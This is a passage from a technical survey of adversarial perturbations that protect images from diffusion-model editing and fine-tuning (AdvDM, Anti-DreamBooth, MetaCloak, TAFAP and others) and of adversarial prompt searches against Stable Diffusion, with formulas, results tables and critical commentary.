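where $y$ is a target image and $w$ sets the balance. They call the encoder term the "textural" loss and the denoiser term the "semantic" loss. Each iteration draws one timestep, computes both terms and takes a single PGD step. They used 100 steps of 1/255, a budget of 17/255 and a default $w$ of 10,000. The right value depends on the scales of the two terms, so a weight that works in one implementation may not suit another. Even in their own tests, results did not change steadily with $w$, and Liang and Wu suggest that the two terms may partly interfere.

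Liang and Wu's more useful finding for an encoder attack is that the choice of target image affects how well the protection works. They compared four targets under DreamBooth. Unprotected paintings gave an FID of 274. A plain black target raised it only to 326, compared with 393 for a dense pattern of the word "MIST" and 498 for a photograph of a building. Cropping and resizing the protected pictures changed the order, with the repeated pattern at 354, the building at 321 and the black image at 308. Liang and Wu recommend high-contrast targets and think that repetition helps the perturbation survive cropping. With only four targets, it's hard to separate the effects of contrast and repetition from those of other differences between the images.

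*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computes one perturbation for use on many pictures. One of its baselines is an encoder attack that pulls the latents towards a black image. If the weak result for black also holds for editing, this baseline understates what an encoder attack can do.

### Dropping the denoiser's Jacobian

AdvDM backpropagates through the denoiser once per iteration, and that backward pass takes up much of its time and memory. By the chain rule, its gradient is

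$$\nabla_x L = 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!T}\Big(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\Big)^{\!T}(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon).$$

The middle factor is the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each number in the predicted noise changes with each number in the noisy latent. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out, which amounts to replacing it with the identity matrix. The idea comes from score distillation sampling, a technique for generating 3D objects from text.

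The denoiser then needs only a forward pass. The program subtracts the true noise from the prediction and passes the difference into the encoder's backward pass, as if it were the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent. It can also drop the positive factor $2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and each update uses a single timestep.

Omitting the Jacobian from the gradient cut memory use on 512 by 512 images from about 16 GB to 8 GB and time from about 65 seconds to 30, the same as PhotoGuard's encoder attack. The protection barely changed. For the weakest of three edits, FID was 251.82 with the full gradient and 242.53 without the Jacobian, and LPIPS was 0.511 for both.

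Xue and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that the encoder is the model's weak point and the denoiser is robust. After an attack, the latent had changed up to ten times as much as the pixels, relative to the normal range of each. Decoding the perturbed latent without any denoising already produced the blur or coloured patterns seen in the finished edit. When they attacked the latent directly, with a perturbation budget about ten times what they allowed in pixel space, the denoiser's predictions still looked reasonable. An attack on a diffusion model without an encoder also failed.

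This is good evidence that the encoder amplifies the damage, but weaker evidence that the denoiser doesn't matter, partly because Xue and colleagues judged the failed attacks by looking at example pictures. The denoiser still contributes to the attack, because the difference $\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$ determines which way the latent moves.

They also found that minimizing the noise-prediction loss protects pictures by making the edits blurred. This is surprising, since a lower loss should mean that the model handles the picture better. Their explanation is that minimizing the loss pulls the picture towards what is most typical under the model, which in a simple case is an average of its training images. An attack can therefore spoil an edit by lowering the loss as well as by raising it, so its final loss is a poor measure of its success.

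### How the predicted noise cancels the perturbation

In 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning*, proposed a reason why the denoiser is so hard to attack. They consider a perturbation $\delta$ of the latent, which becomes $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$ in the noisy latent. One sampler step then produces, apart from fresh noise,

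$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta,\;t\big)\right).$$

The perturbation has a plus sign and the predicted noise a minus sign. If the component of the predicted noise parallel to $\delta$ points the same way as $\delta$, subtracting it removes some of the perturbation. Li and colleagues call this component the cancellation vector, and what is left of $\delta$ after subtracting it the effective vector. This cancellation is not very surprising, since the denoiser is meant to find and remove whatever doesn't belong in a natural picture.

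They then tracked these lengths during an ordinary attack at $t=100$. The perturbation grew, but the cancellation vector grew with it, and the effective vector got shorter. Li and colleagues blame the squared loss. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the predicted and the true noise, then

$$\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2 = \|\epsilon_\theta\|^2 + \|\epsilon\|^2 - 2\,\|\epsilon_\theta\|\,\|\epsilon\|\cos\varphi .$$

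An attack can raise this by turning the prediction away from the true noise or by making the prediction longer. Making it longer also lengthens the part parallel to $\delta$, so the attack strengthens the very thing that cancels it. Li and colleagues therefore maximize a loss that ignores length:

$$L_{\cos} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[1-\cos(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t),\,\epsilon)\big].$$

For example, suppose the true noise and the prediction both have length 1 and differ by 30 degrees. The squared loss is 0.27 and the cosine loss is 0.13. If the prediction doubles in length without changing direction, the squared loss rises to 1.54 and the cancellation vector doubles. The cosine loss stays at 0.13, so an attack that uses it gains nothing from the extra length. In the paper's measurements at $t=100$, the cosine loss did keep the prediction from growing, and the effective vector became longer.

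However, the effective vector leaves out the coefficients in the sampler formula, which are far from equal. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weight at $t=100$ is 0.95 for the perturbation and about 0.0065 for the predicted noise. A single step therefore cancels very little of the perturbation, and the effect has to build up over many steps. In the one-step estimate $\hat z$ of the clean latent, which stands in for the rest of the chain, the predicted noise has about a third of the perturbation's weight. The mechanism is plausible, but its effect is smaller than it appears in the plots.

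The cosine loss added little protection. Li and colleagues tested it on 500 face photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations, and edited the photographs with SDEdit. At an edit strength ($t_0$) of 0.1, edits of unprotected photographs had an LPIPS of 0.080. AdvDM raised this to 0.292, and AdvDM with the cosine loss raised it to 0.300, an increase of about 4% in the attack's effect. At strength 0.3, the cosine loss raised AdvDM's LPIPS from 0.416 to 0.427. Their complete method, which also fixes the noise and groups timesteps, reached 0.316 at strength 0.1 and 0.439 at strength 0.3. When the noise was already fixed, adding the cosine loss raised LPIPS by only 0.004 at strength 0.1, and FID fell slightly, from 63.46 to 62.66.

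### Computing the full gradient on a small graphics card

Li and colleagues also found a way to save memory without approximating the gradient. The encoder's backward pass needs only one thing from the denoiser, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent, $g_z = \partial L/\partial z$. That is an array no bigger than the latent itself. The computation can therefore run in two parts:

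1. Encode the picture without storing intermediate values, run the denoiser on the noisy latent, and backpropagate only as far as $z$. Keep $g_z$ and free the denoiser's memory.
2. Encode the picture again, this time storing intermediate values, and backpropagate $g_z$ through the encoder to the pixels.

By the chain rule, the gradient is the same as before. Peak memory is now the larger of the two parts instead of their sum, but the encoder has to run twice. The two-part computation saves only memory, while score distillation also saves time because it skips the denoiser's backward pass. *DIA* (2025) splits backpropagation similarly in order to attack inversion, which some editors use to find noise from which the model will reproduce a given picture.

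Li and colleagues tested the idea on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer card on which ordinary AdvDM cannot process a 512 by 512 image. They compared it with two other ways of fitting an attack onto the card, at edit strength 0.3:

| Method | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Attack separate tiles, then reassemble them | 0.188 | 29.65 |
| Score distillation | 0.200 | 33.66 |
| Two-part computation of AdvDM | 0.402 | 74.04 |

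The two-part version is clearly the best choice on a small GPU. The low score for score distillation is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues group the method with the targeted attacks that use an encoder loss, and that description fits only one of the variants Xue and colleagues proposed. The low score may therefore have little to do with the missing Jacobian.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary. The two-part computation is mathematically the same as AdvDM, yet it scored 0.402, while AdvDM scored 0.416 in the main experiment at the same edit strength. Random draws or a difference in setup could explain the gap of 0.014. Because that gap is larger than the 0.011 that the cosine loss added at that strength, it's hard to be sure without repeated runs that the cosine loss helps at all.

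### Do targeted or untargeted attacks protect better?

Li and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks, such as AdvDM and their own, protect high-resolution images better than targeted ones. Xue and colleagues report nearly the opposite on FID. Both papers use SDEdit as the editor, and in both, higher scores mean stronger protection.

| Test | Measure | AdvDM | PhotoGuard (encoder) | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
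| Xue and colleagues, 16/255, weakest edit | FID | 251.82 | 342.48 | 346.70 |
| | LPIPS | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.543 |
| Xue and colleagues, 16/255, strongest edit | FID | 297.33 | 375.32 | 372.00 |
| | LPIPS | 0.632 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| Li and colleagues, 8/255, strength 0.1 | FID | 62.65 | 46.61 | 46.92 |
| | LPIPS | 0.292 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Li and colleagues, 8/255, strength 0.3 | FID | 84.71 | 54.24 | 53.03 |
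| | LPIPS | 0.416 | 0.275 | 0.274 |

The most obvious difference is the budget. A targeted attack has to move the latent a long way towards one point, and a budget of 8/255 may be too small for that, while an untargeted attack can do damage by moving it in any direction. The choice of measure also matters. FID compares whole sets of images, so it should rise sharply when every edit carries traces of the same target pattern. On LPIPS, AdvDM overtakes the targeted attacks at the stronger edits even in Xue and colleagues' results. The two papers also used different images, so the budget explanation remains a guess until someone runs all the attacks at both budgets on the same set.

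*Mist* is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Liang and Wu argue for including a target, but their only evidence for image-to-image editing is example pictures. They took measurements only for fine-tuning, where the untargeted loss alone did better under Textual Inversion (FID 466 against 419) and the targeted loss alone did better under DreamBooth (393 against 376). In the table above, Mist and PhotoGuard are almost indistinguishable, which suggests that Mist's denoiser term, at its usual weight, contributes little to protection against editing.

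PhotoGuard's encoder attack is targeted and stops at the encoder, while AdvDM is untargeted and runs through the denoiser, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of having a target. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, which is targeted and runs through the denoiser, beat the encoder attack. Liang and colleagues tried an untargeted encoder attack, which pushes the latent away from its original position. Under Textual Inversion it came close to AdvDM, with an FID of 175 against 186. Neither result suggests that having a target makes an attack weak.

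A protector limited to 8/255 has good reason to start with AdvDM, using the two-part computation if memory is short. At 16/255 the best choice depends on what counts as a spoiled edit, and human rankings differ from the automatic scores. Xue and colleagues asked 53 people to rank the protections, with 5 points for the best. The version of score distillation that minimizes the loss came first with 4.34, followed by PhotoGuard with 3.23 and AdvDM with 2.03, although AdvDM had a higher FID than the score distillation method at every edit strength.

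## Building a perturbation for images that will be used for fine-tuning

Someone who edits a protected picture runs a fixed model on it, but someone who fine-tunes a model uses the picture only as training data. The perturbation can therefore affect the generated images only through the fine-tuned weights, and the protector has to publish the perturbed picture before those weights exist.

### A problem with two levels

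Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the clean photographs and $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ their perturbations. The customizer solves the inner problem, which is ordinary DreamBooth training on the protected pictures:

$$\theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L_{db}(\theta,\; x_i+\delta_i).$$

The protector solves the outer problem, anticipating the result:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \sum_i L\big(\theta^*(\delta),\; x_i\big),$$

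where $L$ is the noise-prediction loss. Le and colleagues evaluate the outer loss on the clean photographs, because the goal is a model that handles the person's real appearance badly. They would rather have scored the generated pictures, but found no single measure that covers both image quality and identity.

The perturbation affects the outer loss only through the weights $\theta^*$, so if the protector treats them as constants, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is exactly zero. Computing the true gradient requires backpropagating through about 1,000 training steps. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) note in *MetaCloak* that a computation graph of that length would not fit in memory on most machines.

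A single training step shows what the protector would ideally optimize. With learning rate $\beta$ and starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$L(\theta_1, x) \approx L(\theta_0, x) - \beta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x),\ \nabla_\theta L_{db}(\theta_0, x+\delta)\big\rangle .$$

The inner product measures how much training on the perturbed picture helps with the clean one, so a good perturbation makes it small or negative. Optimizing it over $\delta$ requires second derivatives of the denoiser. Most methods avoid these by replacing $x$ with $x+\delta$ in the outer loss and holding the weights fixed during each PGD step. This is AdvDM's attack, except that the protector tries to use weights like the ones the customizer will have. The substitution can fail because a high loss on the perturbed picture gives training a large error to correct, and correcting it won't necessarily make the model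 worse at drawing the person.

### Anti-DreamBooth: training and attacking in turns

Le and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the weights. The simpler one, fully-trained surrogate model guidance (FSMG), fine-tunes a model on a few clean pictures of the person, freezes it, and runs 100 PGD iterations against it. This surrogate has been trained on the person and the keyword "sks", but the customizer's model will have been trained on perturbed pictures.

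The second method, alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL), tries to close that gap. It starts with a pretrained surrogate $\theta$ and repeats four steps:

1. Copy $\theta$ to a temporary model $\theta'$.
2. Train $\theta'$ briefly on the clean reference pictures.
3. Use PGD to perturb the pictures for publication, so that the noise-prediction loss of $\theta'$ rises.
4. Discard $\theta'$ and train $\theta$ briefly on the newly perturbed pictures.

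The surrogate $\theta$ therefore trains only on perturbed pictures, as the customizer's model will. Le and colleagues ran 50 iterations, which took five minutes on an A100, compared with two minutes for FSMG. They tested both methods on 50 people from each of the face datasets VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with four protected pictures per person. The targeted version in the table pulls the model's output towards a picture of someone else.

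| Protection | VGGFace2 FDFR | VGGFace2 ISM | CelebA-HQ FDFR | CelebA-HQ ISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| FSMG | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| ASPL | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Targeted ASPL | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Forty people also looked at sets of six pictures generated for each VGGFace2 identity. On average, they counted 4.72 good-quality pictures per set without protection and 0.42 with ASPL. The number of pictures that showed the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

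Le and colleagues conclude that ASPL defends better because it imitates the customizer more closely. Their table supports this only on VGGFace2. On CelebA-HQ, FSMG was slightly ahead on both measures, and it stayed ahead with the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person". Most of the protection therefore seems to come from using a surrogate already trained on images of the person, with little consistent benefit from ASPL's alternation.

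### MetaCloak: several surrogates and random transformations

Liu, Fan and colleagues object to ASPL's second step because the customizer never trains on the clean reference pictures, so including them pushes the surrogate away from the path the customizer's model will follow. They also worry that a perturbation computed along one training run will overfit to that run.

MetaCloak uses a pool of five surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning. If the longest run has 1,000 steps, the five have trained on clean pictures for 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 steps. Each crafting step then goes as follows:

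1. Pick one surrogate at random and copy it.
2. Train the copy for $K$ steps on the current perturbed pictures, to see where training is heading.
3. Apply a random transformation to the perturbed pictures, and compute the copy's noise-prediction loss on the result.
4. Take a PGD step that raises this loss.
5. Train the original surrogate for one step on the perturbed pictures and return it to the pool.

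The random transformation in step 3 implements expectation over transformation, a standard way to keep a perturbation effective after the image is processed. The attacker averages the loss over many random transformations of the input, which here include Gaussian blur, flips, crops and resizing. Liu, Fan and colleagues used a budget of 11/255 and 4,000 crafting steps, which took about three GPU hours per person.

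The look-ahead is only one training step ($K=1$), shorter than the description suggests. They don't differentiate through it, so each gradient is an ordinary gradient at the weights after that step.

The tests on VGGFace2 fine-tuned both the denoiser and the text encoder, once on the pictures as published and once with the transformations applied. The face score is a detector's average confidence that the picture contains a face, and the identity score is a similarity from −1 to 1. A lower score on either means a stronger attack.

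| Protection | Face score, plain | Face score, transformed | Identity, plain | Identity, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.435 |
| FSMG | 0.423 | 0.911 | −0.234 | 0.273 |
| ASPL | 0.341 | 0.879 | −0.342 | 0.193 |
| MetaCloak | 0.296 | 0.432 | −0.051 | −0.151 |

Once the customizer transforms the pictures, MetaCloak is the only one of these that still prevents many faces from appearing. On untransformed pictures its advantage is small, and on identity it does worse than both older methods, although Liu, Fan and colleagues describe it as better there too. (On CelebA-HQ it did have the lowest identity score.)

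In the *MetaCloak* ablation, most of the robustness came from the random transformations. ASPL's face score on transformed pictures was 0.879. Adding the surrogate pool alone lowered it to 0.787, adding the transformations alone lowered it to 0.515, and adding both lowered it to 0.432. A later variant, *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), keeps the same outer loss and aims for robustness to JPEG compression.

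### DisDiff: erasing the rare word

During DreamBooth training, the model learns to associate the keyword "sks" with the person. *Disrupting Diffusion* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) shows this with cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each position in the picture draws on each word. After ordinary customization, the map for "sks" is bright over the face, and the map for "person" is much fainter. The paper's method, DisDiff, tries to break the link between "sks" and the face.

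It averages the attention maps from the denoiser's 16 by 16 layers and smooths them slightly. If $a_{w,p}$ is the value of word $w$'s map at position $p$, and $s$ stands for "sks", the keyword's share of the total squared attention is

$$E_s = \frac{\sum_p a_{s,p}^2}{\sum_w\sum_p a_{w,p}^2}, \qquad L_{CAE} = (1-E_s)^2 .$$

The attack maximizes $L_{CAE}$, which drives the share towards zero. Reducing the share from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.81. The complete objective is the DreamBooth loss plus $0.1\,L_{CAE}$. The attack runs in a loop much like ASPL's, with 50 iterations of three surrogate training steps and six PGD steps each. If all three training steps use perturbed pictures, the surrogate gets 150 such steps in total, compared with the customizer's 1,000, so its training covers only the early part of the process it is meant to imitate.

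On VGGFace2, Liu, An and colleagues report an FDFR of 0.77 and an ISM of 0.27, compared with 0.62 and 0.32 for their rerun of Anti-DreamBooth. The difference was larger for the portrait prompt, with an FDFR of 0.95 against 0.72 and an ISM of 0.06 against 0.27. On CelebA-HQ the gains were smaller, and ISM for the portrait prompt was slightly worse (0.34 against 0.33). These results come from combining the attention loss with a scheduler that changes the PGD step size with the timestep. In an ablation, each helped on its own.

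DisDiff's results hardly changed when the customizer used "t@t" in place of "sks" (FDFR 0.73, ISM 0.28), even though its loss is aimed at "sks". Liu, An and colleagues explain that attention weights add up to 1, so erasing "sks" increases the other words' weights, and that this erases the substitute keyword too. But it is hard to see why a larger weight would erase a word. A simpler explanation is that the DreamBooth part of the loss doesn't depend much on the keyword. Anti-DreamBooth, which has no attention term, was just as stable in the same test (FDFR 0.60, ISM 0.34).

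### Is it worth simulating the customizer's training?

These methods all use most of their computation on surrogate models that they train. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this training is necessary. The paper tests nine existing protections and its own at a perturbation budget of 12/255, against customizers who fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. Its combined score, $(1-\text{FDFR})\times\text{ISM}$, is low when few faces are detected in the generated images or when the faces don't match the person.

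| Protection | Combined score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | – |
| AdvDM | 0.345 | 11 |
| MetaCloak | 0.331 | 1,667 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.311 | 92 |
| ACE | 0.185 | 34 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.151 | 4 |
| PDM (their own) | 0.061 | 1 |

MetaCloak and Anti-DreamBooth barely beat AdvDM, which uses a pretrained model that never trains. PhotoGuard, which here attacks only the encoder, beats all three.

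This conflicts with the earlier tests. On untransformed VGGFace2 pictures, Liu, Fan and colleagues measured a face score of 0.933 for a version of AdvDM and 0.341 for ASPL. One possible reason is that they fine-tuned all the weights, which may move the model further from its pretrained state than LoRA does, but this is a guess because the model versions and budgets also differed. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) tested eight methods under DreamBooth in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*. They found that no method was best overall and that results varied a great deal from person to person. AdvDM and ASPL scored close together there too (FID 344 and 356), but the study measured image quality, not identity.

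PDM is a small diffusion model that Park and colleagues trained once to produce perturbations. Its strength comes largely from the loss. Let $r_p$ be the error in the predicted noise for a protected picture, $\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon$, and let $r_t$ be the average error for one fixed target image. The attack maximizes

$$\frac{\langle r_p, r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|_2},$$

which pushes the errors of all protected pictures in the same direction. The weights stay at their pretrained values throughout.

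*Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023) introduced ACE, a targeted attack. Its hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches the model a bias that reverses the errors in the protected pictures, and that this bias then affects everything the model generates. If the errors all share one pattern, the bias does too, whereas errors from an untargeted attack differ from picture to picture and leave no consistent bias.

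Park and colleagues tested this by changing only the loss within one PGD procedure. An untargeted attack produced the largest errors, with an average length of 57.4, but a poor combined score of 0.346 (lower is better). Their loss produced smaller errors, averaging 52.1, but scored 0.069. Making $r_p$ match $r_t$ exactly scored 0.360, because the attack then also shrinks the error at the pretrained weights, as the customizer's own training tries to do. The direction of the error therefore matters at least as much as its size, and a protector can exploit this without simulating any training. So far, the evidence comes only from LoRA customization.

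### Steering towards a chosen identity

ACE and PDM use a target, which can be any convenient image, but the goal is still to damage the output. A protector might instead want the customized model to draw someone else's face clearly. Success then means that FDFR stays low, similarity to the owner falls, and similarity to the chosen person rises. If the owner recognizes the chosen face in a generated picture, that is also evidence that someone trained on the protected photographs.

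Le and colleagues made an early attempt at targeting with a version of ASPL. They expected a single target to stop the perturbations of different pictures from cancelling each other out, but it hardly changed the results, and choosing a target with a very different face didn't help much.

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, blame the use of isolated snapshots of the weights. Their method, TAFAP, borrows from dataset distillation, which builds a small synthetic dataset that trains a model in the same way as a large real one. First they fine-tune a model with LoRA on pictures of the target person and save the weights after every step. They call this record the expert trajectory. Each update of the perturbation then has four parts:

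1. Pick a random step $i$ of the expert trajectory and load its weights $W_{i,t}$.
2. Train from there for $k=8$ steps on the protected pictures, reaching $W_{i+k,p}$.
3. Measure the distance to the weights that the expert reached after the same number of steps:

$$L = \frac{\|W_{i+k,p}-W_{i+k,t}\|_2^2}{\|W_{i+k,t}-W_{i,t}\|_2^2}.$$

4. Backpropagate through all eight training steps to the pixels, and take a signed step that lowers $L$.

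A loss of 0 means that the protected pictures moved the weights exactly as the target's pictures did. If the weights hadn't moved, the loss would be 1. Unlike ASPL and MetaCloak, TAFAP differentiates through training. LoRA makes this practical because a snapshot of its weights takes only about 3 MB.

Lee and colleagues used three expert trajectories, 2,000 updates and a budget of 12.75/255, with 12 pictures per person at 256 by 256 pixels.

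| Protection | ISM with the owner | ISM with the target | FDFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.042 | 0.000 |
| Targeted ASPL | 0.226 | 0.147 | 0.134 |
| Mist | 0.368 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 | 0.019 |
| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 | 0.000 |

TAFAP hides the owner only slightly better than targeted ASPL, but it is the only method here that produces much likeness to the target. Its score of 0.393 shows a substantial but incomplete likeness, since a model trained on unprotected pictures reached 0.536 for its own subject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs blend the two faces. The comparison also puts Mist and ACE at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues kept only the targeted losses from these methods and replaced the chaotic patterns the methods were designed for with photographs of people.

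TAFAP matches eight-step pieces from the first 600 steps of training, and each piece starts from weights that have already learned the target person. The paper's claim that it controls the entire training trajectory is therefore too strong. The customizer starts from the pretrained model, so small mismatches can add up during training. LoRA's matrices also start from random values, and every experiment used the same random seed, so it would be useful to know how much a different seed weakens the steering.

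### What each method takes for granted

All four methods compute the perturbation for the training prompt "a photo of sks person" and are designed for a customizer who has only protected pictures. Their developers tested different departures from these assumptions.

| Method | Training prompt and keyword | Model | Clean pictures in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | Measured with another prompt and another keyword | Stable Diffusion 2.1; measured on other versions, LoRA and Textual Inversion | Measured with one to three out of four |
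| MetaCloak | Varied only the prompt used for generation | Stable Diffusion 2.1-base; measured on the online service Replicate | Measured with one to three out of four |
| DisDiff | Measured with another prompt and another keyword | Stable Diffusion 2.1; measured on 1.4, 1.5, LoRA and Textual Inversion | No measurement |
| TAFAP | No measurement | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA; other versions in example pictures only | No measurement |

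*DLADiff* (2025) also drops the assumption that the customizer will fine-tune a model. It defends against fine-tuning as well as zero-shot methods that copy a person without any training.

Clean pictures may be the most serious of these problems. When Liu, Fan and colleagues replaced one of four protected pictures with a clean one, MetaCloak's face score on untransformed pictures rose from 0.068 to 0.794. The same replacement lowered ASPL's FDFR only from 0.63 to 0.50. The two tests are not directly comparable, and the starting value of 0.068 is far below the 0.296 in MetaCloak's main results, which suggests a smaller or easier sample. Still, a person with even one unprotected portrait online can't count on the scores these methods reach when every picture is protected.

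## Building an adversarial prompt

A tester who needs a prompt made of real words or characters can't simply follow the gradient the way PGD does with pixels. Suppose the tester wants to replace one word in "a dog on a beach" so that the model stops drawing the dog. The gradient for the embedding of "beach" shows how to shift that vector to raise the loss, but after a small shift the nearest word is still "beach". The tester has to jump to another word's embedding, and the gradient at "beach" is a poor predictor of the loss that far away.

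Trying every string is impractical, since the 95 or so keyboard characters make nearly 8 billion five-character strings. Instead, attackers commonly search over characters using the loss only to compare candidates, learn a probability distribution over words, or optimize an embedding while repeatedly replacing it with the embedding of the nearest real word.

### Searching over characters

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, add one extra "word" of up to five characters to the end of a prompt. If $f$ is CLIP's text encoder, $p$ the original prompt and $p'$ the altered one, they solve

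$$\min_{p'}\ \cos\big(f(p),\,f(p')\big).$$

This formula doesn't include the image model, so the search never runs the denoiser and involves no timesteps. The attacker generates images only afterwards, to check whether the string worked.

They compared three search methods. The greedy method picks the five characters that lower the similarity most. The genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidate strings and mutates them over 50 generations, which takes about 1,000 runs of the text encoder. The third, a version of PGD, treats the choice of token as a set of adjustable weights and takes 100 gradient steps. They tested all three on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and 10 pictures for each. The CLIP score in the table measures the similarity between a picture and a text, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

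| Added string | Similarity to the whole prompt (untargeted) | Similarity to the object to remove (targeted) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random strings do almost nothing, so the damage depends on which characters are chosen. It can be hard to see why a particular string works. One string turned a bicycle in front of a brick wall into something like a robot, and Zhuang and colleagues suspected that it had completed "wall" to make the film title *WALL-E*. But adding the missing letter or the title directly barely changed the score, which went from 0.293 for the original prompt to between 0.285 and 0.297. The string found by the search lowered it to 0.217.

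The suffix works without changing the row that the denoiser receives for "bicycle", because CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right. The suffix changes only its own rows and the ones after it, including the row for the end of the text, which summarizes the whole prompt.

The targeted version tries to remove one object and leave the rest of the picture alone. To remove a young man from a picture of a snake and a young man, for example, the attacker proceeds as follows:

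1. Write ten sentences about different scenes that all end with "and a young man".
2. Delete that phrase from each sentence, and subtract the embedding of the shortened sentence from that of the full one. Call the differences $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$.
3. Keep dimension $j$ of the embedding only if $\big|\sum_i \text{sign}(d_{i,j})\big| > 9$.
4. Search for a string that lowers the cosine similarity on those dimensions alone.

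The rule in step 3 requires all ten signs to agree, since a single disagreement would bring the sum down to 8. If the signs were coin flips, all ten would agree once in 512 times, or for one or two of the 768 dimensions, so few dimensions should pass by chance.

However, nothing in step 4 keeps the rest of the picture unchanged, because the loss does not constrain the other dimensions. Zhuang and colleagues show examples in which the background survived, but their scores measure only how well the object disappeared, so only the examples support their claim that the attack is precise.

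### Does a changed embedding mean a changed picture?

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, ran a similar attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on SDXL, a larger successor with two CLIP text encoders. Their search may insert, delete or replace characters anywhere in the prompt, but it may not create new English words. Without that rule, the search turned "bear" into "beer", and the model correctly drew something else, which should not count as a failure.

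They also fine-tuned the text encoders as a defence. The training finds a damaging edit for each caption, then adjusts the encoder so that the edited caption gets nearly the same embedding as the original had. The table gives the CLIP score (times 100) between the picture and the original caption.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, hardened | SDXL | SDXL, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
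| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

SDXL's second encoder gives it only a little protection. Hardening the encoder helps more, but less than embedding similarity suggests. After one edit to a Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompt, the similarity between the original and altered embeddings was 0.56 with the ordinary encoder and 0.87 with the hardened one, but the score of the pictures rose by less than half a point. Embedding similarity is evidently good enough for ranking candidate strings on one encoder, but it's a poor way to decide which of two models is more robust, so testers have to generate pictures to make that comparison.

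### Learning a distribution over words

ATM, the method of Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, does use pictures in its loss. It adds or replaces whole words, and it makes the choice of word differentiable with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. For each position $k$ in the prompt, the attacker stores a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores to weights:

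$$w_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $g_{k,i}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. The text encoder receives the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by $w_{k,i}$. A small change in the scores changes this average slightly, so gradient descent works again.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "hat", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.3, 1.8 and −0.2. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.37, 0.60 and 0.03, a blend that matches no word. At a temperature of 0.1, the weight on "dog" is 0.993, so the blend is almost exactly "dog". Another draw of the noise would often favour "cat", so the search keeps trying alternatives instead of settling on the first good word.

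One search step then goes as follows:

1. Draw the noise and compute the blended embeddings, leaving the noun for the requested object unchanged.
2. Generate a complete picture from random noise.
3. Have a CLIP classifier choose among the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard image dataset.
4. Update the scores $\omega$ to make the requested category less likely than its strongest competitor.

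Two further loss terms keep the prompt readable and close in meaning to the original.

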